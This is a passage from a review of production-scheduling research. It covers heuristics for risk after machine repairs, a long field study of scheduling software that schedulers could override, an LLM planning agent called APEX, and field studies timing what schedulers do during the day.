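3. Divide the ordinary priority by 1 + β × α × share, where β sets the strength of the correction.
4. Run the job with the highest result.

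The third step uses the recovery speed again because waiting is more useful when the machine recovers quickly, since a short delay then removes most of the risk.

Suppose a delicate job has a weight of 3 and several sturdy jobs have a weight of 2. All take 2 hours and none has any slack, so their ordinary priorities are 1.5 and 1. The delicate job would take twice as long right after the repair (τ = 1), while the sturdy ones would be unaffected (τ = 0). With α = 1 per hour and β = 2, the delicate job's priority immediately after the repair is 0.75, so a sturdy job runs first. When that job finishes two hours later, the delicate job's priority has risen to 1.21, and it runs next.

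X and Y would need a much stronger correction, because X's ordinary priority is ten times Y's if neither has slack. The share in the second step is always below 1, so Averse-1 cannot put Y first unless β × α is greater than 9. The formula also does not include the cost of scrap, so a user would have to convert the lost material into extra hours. McKay and Black list how to model quality and yield directly as an open question.

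### Simulation tests

The researchers first tested Averse-1 on a simulated machine with a fixed set of jobs. The 81 cases combined three recovery speeds, three levels of job sensitivity and nine levels of due-date difficulty. When trouble came as expected, Averse-1 produced 7.8% less weighted lateness than the ordinary rule. The gain was 14.2% for highly sensitive jobs and 2.5% for the least sensitive, and it was 11.8% with loose due dates and 5.0% with tight ones. Averse-1 also did 4.8% better than a version of the ordinary rule that included the extra time in its processing times. In 27 corresponding cases where the machine ran normally after all, the unneeded caution made the result 0.7% worse.

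Taken at face value, the averages mean that the precaution is worthwhile if trouble follows more than about one repair in twelve. But the tests favored the formula, because the simulated risk faded just as the formula assumes and the program had the correct sensitivities and recovery speed. The results support the logic of the habit, but no human scheduler took part, so they can't show that a given scheduler applied it to the right jobs.

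A second version, Averse-2, also acts before an expected event, such as an upgrade, and handles jobs that arrive over time. It relies on predictions of when the event will start, how long it will last, how severe the risk will be and how fast the machine will recover. The researchers modeled a scheduler's skill by how closely these predictions cluster around the true values. When the event happened, Averse-2 had 14.1% less weighted lateness than a comparable rule that ignored the risk, and 6.1% less than one that added the risk to its processing times. When nothing happened, it did about 1% worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

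Averse-3 is designed to keep an important job from being half finished when the event begins, since an interrupted job may need a second set-up or end up as scrap. Schedulers do this by leaving the machine idle or filling the gap with a less important job. When the event's timing was known exactly, Averse-3 eliminated interruptions but produced 2.1% more weighted lateness than Averse-2. When the estimated timing of an event ten hours away was typically off by one hour, Averse-3 could still cut interruptions by 68%, with 4.4% more lateness, provided it could leave the machine idle.

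The researchers also tested making a small batch first, a precaution the scheduler Ralph had used. The simulated test batch was 10% of the order and ran immediately before the rest, so that any scrap would be confined to that batch.

| | Total cost | Weighted lateness |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble, no test batch | 2,540 | 164,030 |
| Trouble, test batch | 2,367 | 146,660 |
| No trouble, test batch | 2,321 | 141,560 |
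| No trouble, no test batch | 2,282 | 129,660 |

McKay and Black conclude that a test batch helps more when trouble comes than it hurts when trouble doesn't. This holds for both cost and lateness, but the margin is much larger for cost. On these averages, a test batch lowers expected cost if the chance of trouble is above about 18%, but lowers expected lateness only if it is above about 41%. A scheduler concerned mainly with delivery dates therefore needs a much stronger suspicion of trouble to justify the extra set-up.

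Some jobs are risky whatever state the machine is in, and schedulers hold them back from busy machines as if they took longer than the database lists. *A parallel machine extension to aversion dynamics scheduling* (Black and McKay, 2012) adds that at times of peak load schedulers occasionally move such jobs to an older or slower machine. The researchers proved that if the aim is to minimize the weighted time until jobs are finished, and the average amount of trouble is known, the best processing time for a rule to assume is the average with trouble included. Any extra safety margin makes the expected result worse. When the aim was to minimize weighted lateness and due dates were loose, even the average was usually too cautious, because the slack in the schedule could absorb an occasional bad job.

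### Buffers and rescheduling

Most research on factory scheduling under uncertainty uses other methods. Aytug, Lawley and colleagues (2003) divide this research into three approaches in *Executing production schedules in the face of uncertainties*. Completely reactive methods make no schedule in advance and rely on dispatching rules. Robust scheduling builds a schedule that can absorb disruption, for instance one with gaps. Predictive-reactive scheduling produces a full schedule and then changes or replaces it when something goes wrong.

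Gaps in a schedule mainly protect the people who rely on it. Uzsoy, McKay and O'Donovan (1999) point out that a plant also uses its schedule to plan purchasing, maintenance and deliveries. When they inserted idle time into the schedule of a machine that broke down at random, jobs finished much closer to their planned times, and total lateness rose only slightly. More recent work looks for the best places to put the gaps. In tests reported in *Robust Parallel Machine Scheduling* (2025), an algorithm that assigned jobs and gaps at the same time produced the most robust schedules.

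In the example, the scheduler could run X first and leave a two-hour gap after it. Y would then always finish at hour 6, and the expected cost would rise only from 60.6 to 62.0. The shipping department could book a truck for Y with confidence, but X's material would be at just as much risk. Rescheduling would not help X either, because once the machine has spoiled the material, no new sequence can recover the cost of 100.

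Rescheduling is more useful when the damage comes from the delays that follow. Aytug and his co-authors found broad agreement in the literature that revising a schedule more often helps a lot at first and then hardly at all. They also found that a schedule from an optimization program tends to beat simple dispatching when uncertainty is low, but loses its advantage above a certain threshold because the problem the program is solving no longer matches conditions on the shop floor. Nobody had worked out how to predict that threshold for a given plant. For plants with very high uncertainty, they suggest that managers would do better to reduce its causes than to buy more sophisticated scheduling logic.

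The review also classifies uncertainty by its cause, context and impact, and by whether a method allows for it in advance or responds afterward. Most of the research had considered only breakdowns and varying processing times, and had treated all hours alike. Aversion dynamics was one of the few exceptions, because it considers whether a machine has just been repaired and that this affects some jobs more than others. The review calls the results of this small body of work very promising, though McKay co-wrote the review and was partly judging his own research. More recently, *MAFIG* (2026), a paper on scheduling in emergencies, argued that fixed buffers and conventional rescheduling are often insufficient.

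### Noticing the disturbance

Averse-1 shows that at least some of what looks like a scheduler's intuition can be written as a rule. Writing such rules has become easier. *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs* (2025) describes a language model that repeatedly makes small changes to the code of a scheduling rule for one machine and tests whether they reduce lateness. But a rule like Averse-1 still needs information about when a disturbance has happened, which jobs are sensitive to it and how quickly the machine will recover.

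Forecasts can replace some of a scheduler's guesses. In *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict which jobs would arrive next. On job-shop benchmarks, their system reduced weighted lateness by 6–21% compared with the best of eight classical dispatching rules. But it assumes that everything inside the shop is known and deterministic, so it does not model a machine that is unreliable after a repair.

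Chip factories come closer to automatically noticing risky machines, because they monitor their machines in detail. Reinhardt and Mönch (2017), in *Simulation-Based Optimiziation to Design Equipment Health-Aware Dispatching Rules*, scored how well each machine suited each lot (a batch of wafers) from 0 to 1. In their simulation, a lot that ran on a machine with a score below 0.6 had a 10% chance of becoming scrap. They combined the score with due dates and processing times in one dispatching rule, which performed well against rules that pursued a single goal. Im and Jang (2025), in *Health Index-Based Risk-Aware Dispatching for Overhead Hoist Transport Systems in Semiconductor Fab*, propose a similar rule for the vehicles that carry wafers. A program that detects abnormal behavior would give each vehicle a health score, and the dispatching rule would keep vehicles with poor scores off busy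 routes. They plan to simulate scores of varying accuracy, because nobody yet knows how well the scores predict real failures.

Scores like these depend on sensors and a long record of similar work, and a job shop that makes a part twice a year may have neither. Someone there has to hear that the technician was unsure about the repair and judge whether the risk to the next job is closer to 15% or 30%.

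## Nine years in one factory with software that schedulers could contradict

A scheduler who has judged the risk of using a newly repaired machine still has to enter that judgment in the schedule, and scheduling software may reject entries that conflict with its data. Over nine years at one factory, McKay and Wiers developed software that would accept such entries. *Integrated decision support for planning, scheduling, and dispatching tasks* (McKay and Wiers, 2003) presented part of the design, and their chapter in the *Handbook of Production Scheduling* reports more of what happened when the software was used.

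The researchers visited the plant every one or two weeks, which comes to roughly 230 to 470 visits. They used ethnographic methods, treating the people in production control as a community and learning its roles, habits and language before deciding what the software should do.

Two parts of the factory needed different software. In the assembly area, one person planned, scheduled and dispatched. The job shop supplied assembly just in time, and several people at different levels jointly ran it. The researchers built one system for a flow shop, where all products go through the same stages in the same order, and another for the job shop.

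The 2003 article is about the person who holds all three roles. It calls the plant a focused factory, meaning one that makes a narrow range of products. Standard software follows hierarchical planning and keeps the planning levels separate, but McKay and Wiers argue that this person needs one seamless system, from the day's work to the five-year plan. With separate levels, someone who postpones an order by two weeks may have to enter the change in the long-term plan, the weekly schedule and the dispatch list.

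### Researchers who built what they studied

The systems changed with the plant's requirements. Over nine years, observers can see whether people still use a function long after its novelty has worn off. However, McKay and Wiers do not list their revisions in the chapter, so readers cannot tell which ones followed a change in the plant and which corrected a mistake in the software.

The researchers were also studying software they had built themselves. This gave them a check on their understanding, because if they had misunderstood how a scheduler assigned crews, the scheduler would have noticed on first using the program. But it also gave them an interest in the program's success. Schedulers who depend on the builders for future corrections may hesitate to say that a whole function is useless. McKay had argued since the 1980s that schedulers use facts no program contains, so he was likely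 to leave plenty of room for manual changes and to take their frequent use as confirmation of his view. After a few years, the software had also become part of how people worked, so anyone who observed their habits was partly observing the software's effects.

McKay and Wiers do not compare the plant with a similar one that used a commercial package. They acknowledge that the findings of long studies do not generalize as they stand, though they consider such studies more rigorous than short ones.

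Few plants will get this much attention from developers. In *Practical Production Control*, a guide for planners and schedulers, McKay and Wiers (2004) advise companies to consider a custom system only after ruling out everything else. Their examples of plants that might qualify include large, extremely dynamic job shops and focused factories where one person does all three jobs, much like the factory they knew best. Their timetable is one to two months for a prototype and another two to three for fine-tuning. They also mention projects that ran for years before being cancelled, and they call the choice of developer crucial.

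### Software in the schedulers' own words

Words such as "job", "crew" and "shift" mean different things in different factories. McKay and Wiers therefore built the screens around the terms and groupings the plant's schedulers already used, so nobody had to learn the programmers' definitions.

In one field study, apparently the one at this factory, people had four ways of stating the load on a machine or line. The chapter does not list them, but it gives hours, piece rates, shift capacity and crew capability as examples of how a plant might measure work. A conventional program would make the user convert everything into one standard unit. The factory's software did the conversion internally and kept showing each figure in the form the scheduler had used.

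Suppose a plan lists 2,200 units for Tuesday. The scheduler may have calculated that from eleven people making 200 each, or from a line rate of 275 an hour over eight hours. If one person calls in sick, the crew-based figure falls to 2,000, but the line-rate figure stays at 2,200 until somebody works out how the absence affects the line. A supervisor who sees only "2,200" cannot tell whether the absence matters.

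The menus were organized by time, because schedulers repeat many tasks at fixed times. The job-shop system had selections for the work done at 6:00, 6:30, 7:00 and 8:00 in the morning, and others for the afternoon. Whenever the researchers saw somebody repeat a series of steps by hand, they combined the steps into one function. The flow-shop menus changed on Fridays and on the first of the month, and also later in the month if nobody had used the system on the first. McKay and Wiers say this arrangement also helped when the regular scheduler was ill or on vacation and a manager had to take over.

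Menus like these fit one factory's timetable, so somebody has to rearrange them if the plant moves its production meeting from 8:00 to 9:30. This work is easy while the developers visit every week but could become a nuisance once the visits stop.

The scheduler could also make each decision individually, apply a group of rules to part of the problem, or let the program make many decisions automatically. In every case, the scheduler could still change the results by hand, both in the reports and in the assignment of work to machines. McKay and Wiers describe decision rules and functions and mention no optimizer, so people in this factory were mostly changing the output of rules whose workings they had learned in training.

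### The machine that became two

The best example of why a scheduler might need this freedom comes from the researchers' field studies. One machine had two stages that were normally bolted and welded together, so the database listed them as a single machine. The job then running used only one stage. The scheduler realized that with a little work the plant could separate the stages and run a different job on the idle one at the same time.

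The database ruled this out because it did not list the machine as able to do the second job, and because it did not allow two jobs on one machine at once. Both rules are part of the first of the four usual conditions for a feasible sequence, so a program enforcing that condition would have rejected a schedule the shop floor could carry out.

In an invented example, job P needs the first stage for 6 hours and is due at 16:00. Job Q needs the second stage for 4 hours and is due at 14:00. The shift starts at 8:00, and separating the stages takes an hour, during which neither can run.

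| Plan | P finishes (due 16:00) | Q finishes (due 14:00) | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, P first | 14:00 | 18:00 | 4 hours |
| One machine, Q first | 18:00 | 12:00 | 2 hours |
| Two machines | 15:00 | 13:00 | 0 hours |

An optimizer working from the database would schedule Q first and could prove that no better sequence existed for a single machine.

A programmer or engineer could have corrected the database, but McKay and Wiers report that there was not enough time. The scheduler wanted to assign the job immediately and print the paperwork that the shop floor needed. McKay and Wiers call the solution the "ability to lie to the computer". The scheduler enters what will run where and when, and the program accepts it even if it is impossible according to the program's data. The job-shop system at the factory in the nine-year study had this ability, and the schedulers used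 it routinely.

The scheduler's entry was accurate and the database was out of date, so "lie" is a slightly misleading word here. But the same function would accept a real mistake, such as a job typed onto the wrong machine. McKay and Wiers argue that a scheduler who routinely solves unusual problems needs complete freedom to break what the program treats as hard limits. A warning that the scheduler can dismiss with one keystroke would preserve that freedom and still catch typing errors. It would not catch a bad decision, such as separating the stages when doing so removes a safety guard, so a plant would still need an engineer to approve that kind of change.

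The software also leaves the underlying data unchanged when it accepts an entry. If the stages stay apart for a month, the scheduler has to contradict the database every day, and the planners will keep promising customers the output of one machine. Somebody should therefore correct the data when an exception keeps recurring.

### Three reports in ten

McKay and Wiers say that schedulers modified about 30% of the job shop's daily reports, some only slightly and others more, so they used their freedom to change the output often enough that a program that didn't allow changes would have caused trouble almost every day. This figure is unrelated to the 30% of enriched data in McKay's thesis that was hard to computerize.

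The 30% figure does not show how much of the schedule they changed. Suppose the system prints ten reports a day with 40 jobs on each. A scheduler who moves one job in each of three reports changes less than 1% of the jobs, while one who rebuilds three reports from scratch changes 30%, yet both have modified 30% of the reports. McKay and Wiers suggest that the share of changed jobs was well below 30% by mentioning that some changes were slight, but they give no figure.

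The percentage of modified reports also doesn't measure how often the scheduler disagreed with the algorithm. Some modifications may have updated a report for a delivery that arrived after the program had run, and others may have corrected the scheduler's own earlier decision. The unmodified 70% may include poor reports that nobody had time to fix. The percentage also depends on the scheduler's habits, and a different scheduler in the same factory might have modified 10% of the reports, or 60%. McKay and Wiers cite an experiment by Moray (1995) with a simulated production system, in which some operators scheduled parts of the system by hand although nothing was going wrong, while others left those decisions to the system.

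Most importantly, the chapter does not report whether the modified reports led to fewer late orders than the originals would have. It presents the routine changes as a sign that the software suited the work, but output that needs correction three times in ten could also mean that the program has poor data or poor rules. To find out which view is closer to the truth, someone would have to save both versions of each report and follow the affected orders.

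The figure looks good next to the field site where schedulers deleted the computer's plan every morning and started again by hand. But McKay and Wiers do not name that site's software, explain why the schedulers rejected its plans or report how well the handmade plans performed. The comparison is therefore between a program that people repaired and one that they bypassed, and it cannot show how much of the difference came from the software's design. The plants and the quality of their data may also have differed.

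Schedulers may delete a plan because it is already out of date. *APEX* cites a 2022 manufacturing case, described by Eriksson, Carlsson and Olsson, in which an APS system updated its plans once a day and fell behind changes during the day. Employees repeatedly overrode the plans. A better interface would not have helped them much unless it also let them update the plan.

### A trusting scheduler and a doubting manager

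Three levels of management above the scheduler read or used the plans. The scheduler trusted the system, but the second-level manager did not and kept questioning whether its plans were feasible.

The scheduler had been trained in how the rules worked and could change any result that looked wrong, so the final plan was partly the scheduler's own. The manager saw only the finished plan. If it had one machine running two jobs at once, the manager could reasonably call it impossible based on the official data. Freedom to contradict the database may therefore have increased the scheduler's trust and reduced the manager's, though McKay and Wiers do not say what the manager's objections were.

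The chapter reviews experiments by Muir and Moray (1996) which suggest that such doubts arise easily. In a simulated process plant, operators trusted automation less after any sign of incompetence, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. A single strange entry in a schedule might similarly reduce a manager's trust in it.

McKay and Wiers responded by adding special reports and letting readers expand or collapse the information behind a decision. Managers could now look up how the system had arrived at a figure such as the 2,200 units. For the two-stage machine, though, a reader would need both an explanation of the program's rules and a note from the scheduler saying that the plant had taken the machine apart. The chapter does not report whether the changes convinced the manager.

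### An agent that changes the model

More recent software offers another way to deal with an incorrect database, by letting planners change the model quickly enough that nobody has to contradict it. Grumbach and Görlitz, of the German company Qunevo, published *APEX* in September 2026. It combines a general scheduling model, a search program and an agent based on OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. The planner makes a request in ordinary language, and the agent translates it into changes to the model, starts the search and explains the result. The search program, not the agent, builds and checks the schedule.

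The planner can fix a job's start time or machine, require one job to run before another, or freeze everything that starts before a certain hour. The planner can also change the order of the goals, enter a machine outage or compare two scenarios. Unlike McKay and Wiers's job-shop system, APEX doesn't let the planner lie to the computer. It rejects any schedule that breaks a rule in the model. To split the two-stage machine, a scheduler would first need to have the second stage added as a separate machine and listed as an option for the waiting job.

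Grumbach and Görlitz tested the agent on an invented factory with four machines and six jobs of two operations each. They gave it eight requests, three times each, and all 24 sessions passed an independent check. A typical session took about 45 seconds. None of the requests added a machine, but several resembled ordinary interventions by a scheduler. For example, when the agent made the cheaper machines the first priority, production cost fell from 30 to 12 units and the plan lengthened from 80 to 150 minutes.

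Another request fixed the first operation of job J2 on machine M2, starting exactly 60 minutes into the plan. The agent entered this correctly each time, and APEX returned a valid plan that took 140 minutes. But the processing times in the paper allow a plan of 95 minutes at the same production cost:

| Machine | Jobs, with start and finish in minutes |
|---|---|
| M1 | J1 (0–20), J5 (20–40), J6 (40–55) |
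| M2 | J4 (0–15), J3 (15–35), J2 (60–80) |
| M3 | J1 (20–35), J3 (35–55), J5 (55–70) |
| M4 | J4 (15–35), J6 (55–70), J2 (80–95) |

No plan can be shorter, because J2 leaves M2 at minute 80 and then needs at least 15 more minutes. The sessions still passed because the checker tested only whether the agent had made the requested change and whether the plan was valid. APEX probably missed the best plan because it places each job behind those already on the machine, so once it has placed J2, it cannot use the free hour before J2. The search also tried only 64 candidates. A scheduler would have good reason to change such a plan by hand, and would need no private knowledge to improve it.

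If the model lacks a rule, a coding agent can write one. Grumbach and Görlitz asked for a penalty that grows with the square of a job's lateness and for a limit on how unevenly the schedule may spread a certain burden among workplaces. In seven attempts, the agent submitted six programs, all of which passed, and ran out of time once. The typical successful session took three to four minutes, compared with the months that McKay and Wiers allow for a custom system, but the agent started from an exact formula. In a factory, somebody first has to find out that the rule exists and what the schedulers mean by it, and McKay and Wiers used their visits for that kind of work.

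Nobody has yet tested APEX with working planners, live factory data or real production. The evidence consists of the agent sessions and the researchers' comparison of search methods on 69 standard scheduling problems. APEX also cannot yet send an approved plan back to a company's other systems. Grumbach and Görlitz propose a field study in which APEX would first run alongside the existing process without controlling production, and planners would then use it under supervision.

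They also propose two separate approvals, one for releasing a plan and one for changing the rules behind future plans. A new rule can pass the technical checks without expressing what the company wants, so a production expert would review it as well. They leave open which changes a planner or an agent could make without asking. The idea would have helped with the two-stage machine only if the scheduler could make the change without asking, because the second job needed to start at once. A company could let schedulers add a temporary machine for one shift on their own authority. The schedulers would then have much the same freedom as those in the nine-year study, and their managers would have a record of the changes.

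## What schedulers do all day

The nine-year study followed a single factory, but researchers at the University of Nottingham in England studied schedulers in several companies to find out what they do and how much of their work is making schedules.

According to Boasson, Crawford and three colleagues, who described the group's methods in 1999, valued experiments but thought they conveyed too little of the complexity and constant change in a real plant. The group therefore worked in factories instead of a laboratory. An experimenter who varies the number of machines may conclude that this matters a great deal, when in practice a scheduler's motivation or relations with a supervisor may matter more. Boasson rightly objects that an experimenter could vary those things too, but somebody first has to discover which factors are worth varying, and watching schedulers at work is a good way to do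 it.

### Seven schedulers in four companies

Jackson, Wilson and MacCarthy published the group's main results in 2004. According to Larco, Fransoo and Wiers (2017), in *Scheduling the scheduling task*, the results cover seven schedulers in four companies. The researchers observed the schedulers, interviewed other key staff, and questioned the schedulers afterward about particular decisions. An observer who sees a scheduler move a job from Tuesday to Wednesday has to ask why, since the reason could be a late delivery, a sick operator or a manager's request. The researchers also had the schedulers check the findings. MacCarthy, Wilson and Crawford (2001), in *Human performance in industrial scheduling*, turned this experience into a framework for other field studies, with a standard set of questions about a plant's environment, its scheduling process and its performance.

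People questioned afterward about a decision may give a sensible reason that occurred to them only later. The schedulers' approval of the findings shows that they recognized their work in them, but it can't show that their decisions were good.

Some schedulers worked alone and others in a team, and their software ranged from state-of-the-art to old systems they struggled with. Even so, MacCarthy reports wide agreement about what they did. They spent little time generating schedules. In most cases an information system, or a program that releases jobs to the shop, had already done that. The schedulers worked on what Jackson and his co-authors call the "transfer of a virtual production plan into production reality".

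A computer-made schedule may assign 40 cabinets to a paint line at two o'clock. Somebody has to check that the doors have arrived, that the paint is the right color and that a painter will be there. If the doors are still at the supplier's, somebody has to get them or find the line other work. A scheduler can spend the whole morning on this without changing the order of the jobs.

In the four companies, a computer usually produced the first schedule. MacCarthy does not name the programs or say whether any contained an optimizer, so that schedule could have been a good one or a simple list of orders by due date.

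The job is much older than the software. The *Handbook of Production Scheduling* quotes a description by Coburn from about 1918, in which the "schedule man" needs the imagination to foresee trouble in his charts. He must then alert the department heads and press them until they act.

### Tasks and roles

Jackson, Wilson and MacCarthy turned their observations into a model that separates schedulers' tasks from their roles. A task is an activity with a goal, and a role is what other people expect of whoever holds the job. The examples here come from an invented furniture factory.

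| | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal task | Work that the company explicitly assigns | Sending the plant manager a daily list of orders that will ship |
| Maintenance task | Work that the scheduler must do to be able to do the job | Comparing the computer's stock of hinges with the storeroom's count |
| Compensation task | Work that makes up for a fault or limit in the formal system | Getting handles by courier because purchasing forgot to order them |
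| Interpersonal role | Building and using a network of contacts | Persuading a supervisor to stay an hour late in return for an earlier favor |
| Informational role | Collecting, checking and passing on information | Hearing six reports about an order and telling the paint line only that the color has changed |
| Decisional role | Predicting and solving problems | Moving the gluing jobs to Thursday on hearing that the glue may be late |

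MacCarthy compares the scheduler's informational role to a hub and a filter. The scheduler receives questions and news from all over the company, and investigates, corrects and interprets them before passing them on.

Schedulers can be hard to replace because of their interpersonal role. A new scheduler gets the software and the written procedures on the first day, but no one owes them favors yet. A scheduler's standing also matters, because a supervisor is less likely to rearrange a shift for someone managers routinely ignore.

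Monitoring links the scheduler's tasks and roles. Schedulers track stock levels and machine use, look out for jobs that will soon join the schedule, and watch for sudden problems such as the failure of a whole process. How they do this depends on the manufacturing process, the organization, the information systems, the people around them and the measures managers use to judge them. MacCarthy warns that a few dominant measures can produce "pathological" behavior. For example, if the furniture factory judged its scheduler only by how busy the machines were, the scheduler could improve the score by scheduling cabinets that nobody had ordered.

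The categories overlap. Getting the handles by courier is a compensation task, but it also involves a decision and probably a favor from the supplier. When Larco, Wiers and Fransoo (2013), in *Scheduling the scheduling task*, applied the model to a chemical company, they found no clear line between tasks and roles and sorted every task by the role it served. The model is therefore more useful as a checklist of what a scheduler's job contains than as a way of adding up its parts. It also implies that software that supports the formal tasks may not help with most of the job. MacCarthy suggests that schedulers also need support in their roles, such as a regular meeting where departments can settle conflicts.

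### From 6:30 to 8:00

McKay and Buzacott described a scheduler's typical daily routine in 2000, and the *Handbook of Production Scheduling* gives the times from the factory that inspired it. The day-shift supervisors there arrived at 6:30, a production status meeting began at 6:50, the day shift started at 7:00, and a full production meeting followed at 8:00. The steps and times in the table are from that account, and the example is invented.

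| Time | Step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before 6:30 | 1. Assess the situation: what the plant has built, what is in stock, and how shipping requirements have changed | The night shift built 180 pumps instead of 240 |
| Before 6:30 | 2. Identify crises | The missing 60 pumps must leave on the noon truck |
| 6:30–6:50 | 3. Resequence and reassign work to solve the crises | A supervisor agrees to run the pumps first and lends a fitter |
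| 6:30–6:50 | 4. Update the rest of the schedule around the solution | The valves move from the morning to the afternoon |
| By 8:00 | 5. Look for future problems | The valves will miss their place on tomorrow's paint line |
| By 8:00 | 6. Solve them by resequencing or, failing that, by relaxing a constraint | The customer agrees to take half the valves a day later |
| By 8:00 | 7. Schedule the routine work by rote | The remaining jobs run in order of due date |

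The scheduler solves the most urgent problems first, then fits the other jobs around those solutions, leaving the easy work for last. This is quick, but it can miss a better schedule. If the valves are nearly as urgent as the pumps, planning both together may work better than fitting the valves in afterward. An optimizer considers all the jobs together, so a fast one could help between 6:30 and 6:50. The scheduler would still have to use those 20 minutes to find out that the supervisor was willing to lend a fitter, and include that in the optimizer's input.

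The timetable also affects what counts as a good schedule. The scheduler has to tell a meeting at 6:50 what the plant will do that day, and a better plan at 7:15 would be too late because the shift would already have started work. The routine also changes with the calendar. New short-term forecasts may arrive every Friday and long-term ones in the last week of the month. A large enough surprise in demand, supply or capacity makes the scheduler start the whole analysis again.

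Morikawa, who led an interview study at Hiroshima University in Japan, found that schedulers repeatedly gathered information, drafted a plan and evaluated it before making it final.

### Factories with and without new software

If generating the schedule is a small part of the job, new planning software should change the rest of the job only a little. A 2001 study by Vernon, summarized by MacCarthy, partly tests this. Vernon observed the production manager who scheduled work at a lingerie factory, both before and during the introduction of material requirements planning (MRP) software. Compiling the schedule was only part of the manager's work, and he spent much of his time gathering information and dealing with problems.

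After the software arrived, the manager began compiling the schedule with the line supervisors, and the process became more transparent to them. People still did the scheduling, as one would expect, because MRP does not choose the sequence of jobs on the shop floor. The software may not be the only cause of the change, since a company that introduces a new system usually also holds more meetings. Some of the cooperation could fade once everyone is used to the system.

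Vernon also asked whether all of the manager's activities added value. Before buying support for a scheduler, a company needs to know whether the trouble lies in its software or its organization. Suppose the manager walks to the cutting room three times a day to learn which fabrics are ready. A shared screen could save him the walk. But if the fabrics are late because the buyers never talk to the supervisors, he would learn of the delay sooner and the fabrics would still be late.

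Webster, also in 2001, described a factory where scheduling was still largely manual. MacCarthy calls the company a cutting tool manufacturer, while the title of Webster's chapter in MacCarthy and Wilson (2001), *Human Performance in Planning and Scheduling*, refers to a machine tool manufacturer. One scheduler there coped with complex production by relying on experience, personal contacts and careful data management, and put much effort into catching problems early. This scheduler had no computer-made schedule to override but still did much the same anticipating and checking as those in the Nottingham studies, so the anticipating is not just a reaction to bad software.

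In Boasson's case study, a scheduler whom Boasson calls Bob built the schedule himself for four production lines at a chemical plant near Washington, D.C. He spent the week entering orders, forecasts and deliveries into a planning program, which turned them into a color-coded display of how many days of stock each product had left. On Wednesday afternoon he decided what each line would make, how much and in what order. A committee of plant managers then reviewed and approved the schedule.

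Boasson watched Bob schedule from four in the afternoon until eleven at night. Bob was often called away to deal with problems around the plant, and the scheduling itself took about six hours, or 15% of a 40-hour week. That figure leaves out some scheduling decisions he had already made while entering the data. Trucks have a weight limit, and small differences in the density of the products affect how much fits on one. The program lacked many such constraints, so he grouped the orders into loads that a truck could carry and spread out production to match.

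### Nineteen shifts in a chemical company

Larco, Fransoo and Wiers timed schedulers' work, which the Nottingham researchers had described but not timed. They studied the European planning department of a large chemical corporation, which had brought 12 planners and 36 schedulers together in one building, away from the plants they served. Four observers followed seven schedulers for a total of nineteen eight-hour shifts and wrote down each task, when it began and ended, and why it stopped. The schedulers used SAP, a common ERP system, to follow stock, demand and deliveries, and separate programs to follow production at each plant.

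The paper includes part of one scheduler's morning:

| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 9:35–9:42 | Compares possible sequences of production orders, then breaks off |
| 9:42–9:51 | Asks the plant about capacity and stocks |
| 9:51–9:58 | Asks a sales representative to delay orders and so free capacity; someone interrupts |
| 9:58–10:01 | Deals with a delivery note for a customer who wants material later |
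| 10:01–10:04 | Answers a sales representative's question about a shortage |
| 10:04–10:06 | Reads an e-mail about sales |
| 10:06–10:27 | Updates the plan for filling drums, then breaks off |
| 10:27–10:33 | Takes a break |
| 10:33–10:35 | Finishes the drum plan and asks for a change to an order |
| 10:35–10:36 | Checks e-mail |

The scheduler spent 30 of these 61 minutes comparing sequences or updating a plan. The request to delay orders changed the problem, much as negotiating with customers had for the scheduler at the circuit board factory. The observers coded this request as rescheduling, so even the time counted as decision-making includes persuading other people.

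Across all the shifts, schedulers spent about half their time in the informational role. The table shows the averages from the 2017 article and the 2013 working paper. The working paper also has figures for each scheduler.

| Role | Average, 2017 | Average, 2013 | Range among the seven, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 50.5% | 49.0% | 34.8–63.9% |
| Decisional | 27.1% | 29.5% | 15.4–43.9% |
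| Monitoring | 10.6% | 9.2% | 5.1–15.0% |
| Transactional | 4.6% | 12.2% | 6.0–23.3% |

The transactional role, an addition to the Nottingham model, covers routine business procedures such as preparing a delivery note. No time is attributed to the interpersonal role alone, probably because a phone call that passes on a fact can also maintain a friendship.

A scheduler spent about four hours of a shift on information and a little over two on decisions, according to the 2017 figures. Most of those decisions were about repairing an existing schedule. Larco and colleagues report an average of nearly eight rescheduling tasks a day, but fewer than one that involved making a new schedule. Their paper gives conflicting totals for the number of tasks per day, so the proportion is more reliable than the counts.

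Individual schedulers differed widely from the averages, and two of the seven spent more time on decisions than on information. The setting probably matters as well, because a scheduler in a distant office has to e-mail or telephone for information that a scheduler in the plant can get by walking through it. The split between information and decisions could be quite different in a factory like the one with the 6:50 meeting.

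Answering questions was a recognized part of the job. In a survey of 21 schedulers at the company, the top priorities were avoiding lost sales, minimizing delays, and responding quickly to the plants and the sales staff. Larco and his co-authors also cite a 2011 survey by de Snoo, van Wezel and Jorna in which 45% of respondents considered quick responses more important than optimizing the schedule, a figure that rose to 55% where uncertainty was high.

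Schedulers left about a quarter of their tasks unfinished at least once, and in at least half of these cases they had interrupted themselves. Because most requests came by e-mail, they could choose when to start about 85% of their tasks. The working paper attributes 61% of tasks to the schedulers' own initiative, but the averages in the later article attribute 62% to requests from others, so it is unclear who initiated most of the work.

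Larco and his co-authors advise schedulers to finish one task before starting another, which would save the time it takes to pick up a task again. The morning in the table suggests an exception. The scheduler stopped comparing sequences at 9:42 to ask about capacity and stocks, and may have needed the answer to choose a sequence. According to the working paper, though, an interruption can help when a scheduler is stuck. In response to the results, the company's managers agreed on rules for typical interruptions, such as not reading e-mail before nine in the morning.

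The seven-step routine is hard to find in this log. Larco and colleagues point out in their working paper that McKay and Buzacott list the steps in a logical order but don't say when to leave one step for another. Still, five of the seven schedulers checked stocks in the morning, which fits the first step. The two accounts may also describe different parts of the day. A meeting at 6:50 forces a scheduler to work through the problems in order, but later in the day requests arrive whenever somebody has a question.

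*The scheduler's balancing act of sensing and reacting* (Larco Martinelli, Fransoo and colleagues, 2020) examines how schedulers learn of problems. It draws on a later job-shadowing study at a Fortune 500 chemical company, possibly the same one. The schedulers gave checking e-mail priority over watching their decision support system for disruptions. In a simulation of the workflow, the researchers found more room for improvement in responding to disruptions displayed by the software than in answering e-mail. In some simulated situations, requests piled up faster than the scheduler could handle them, but changing how often the scheduler checked e-mail and dropped one task for another could bring response times back under control.

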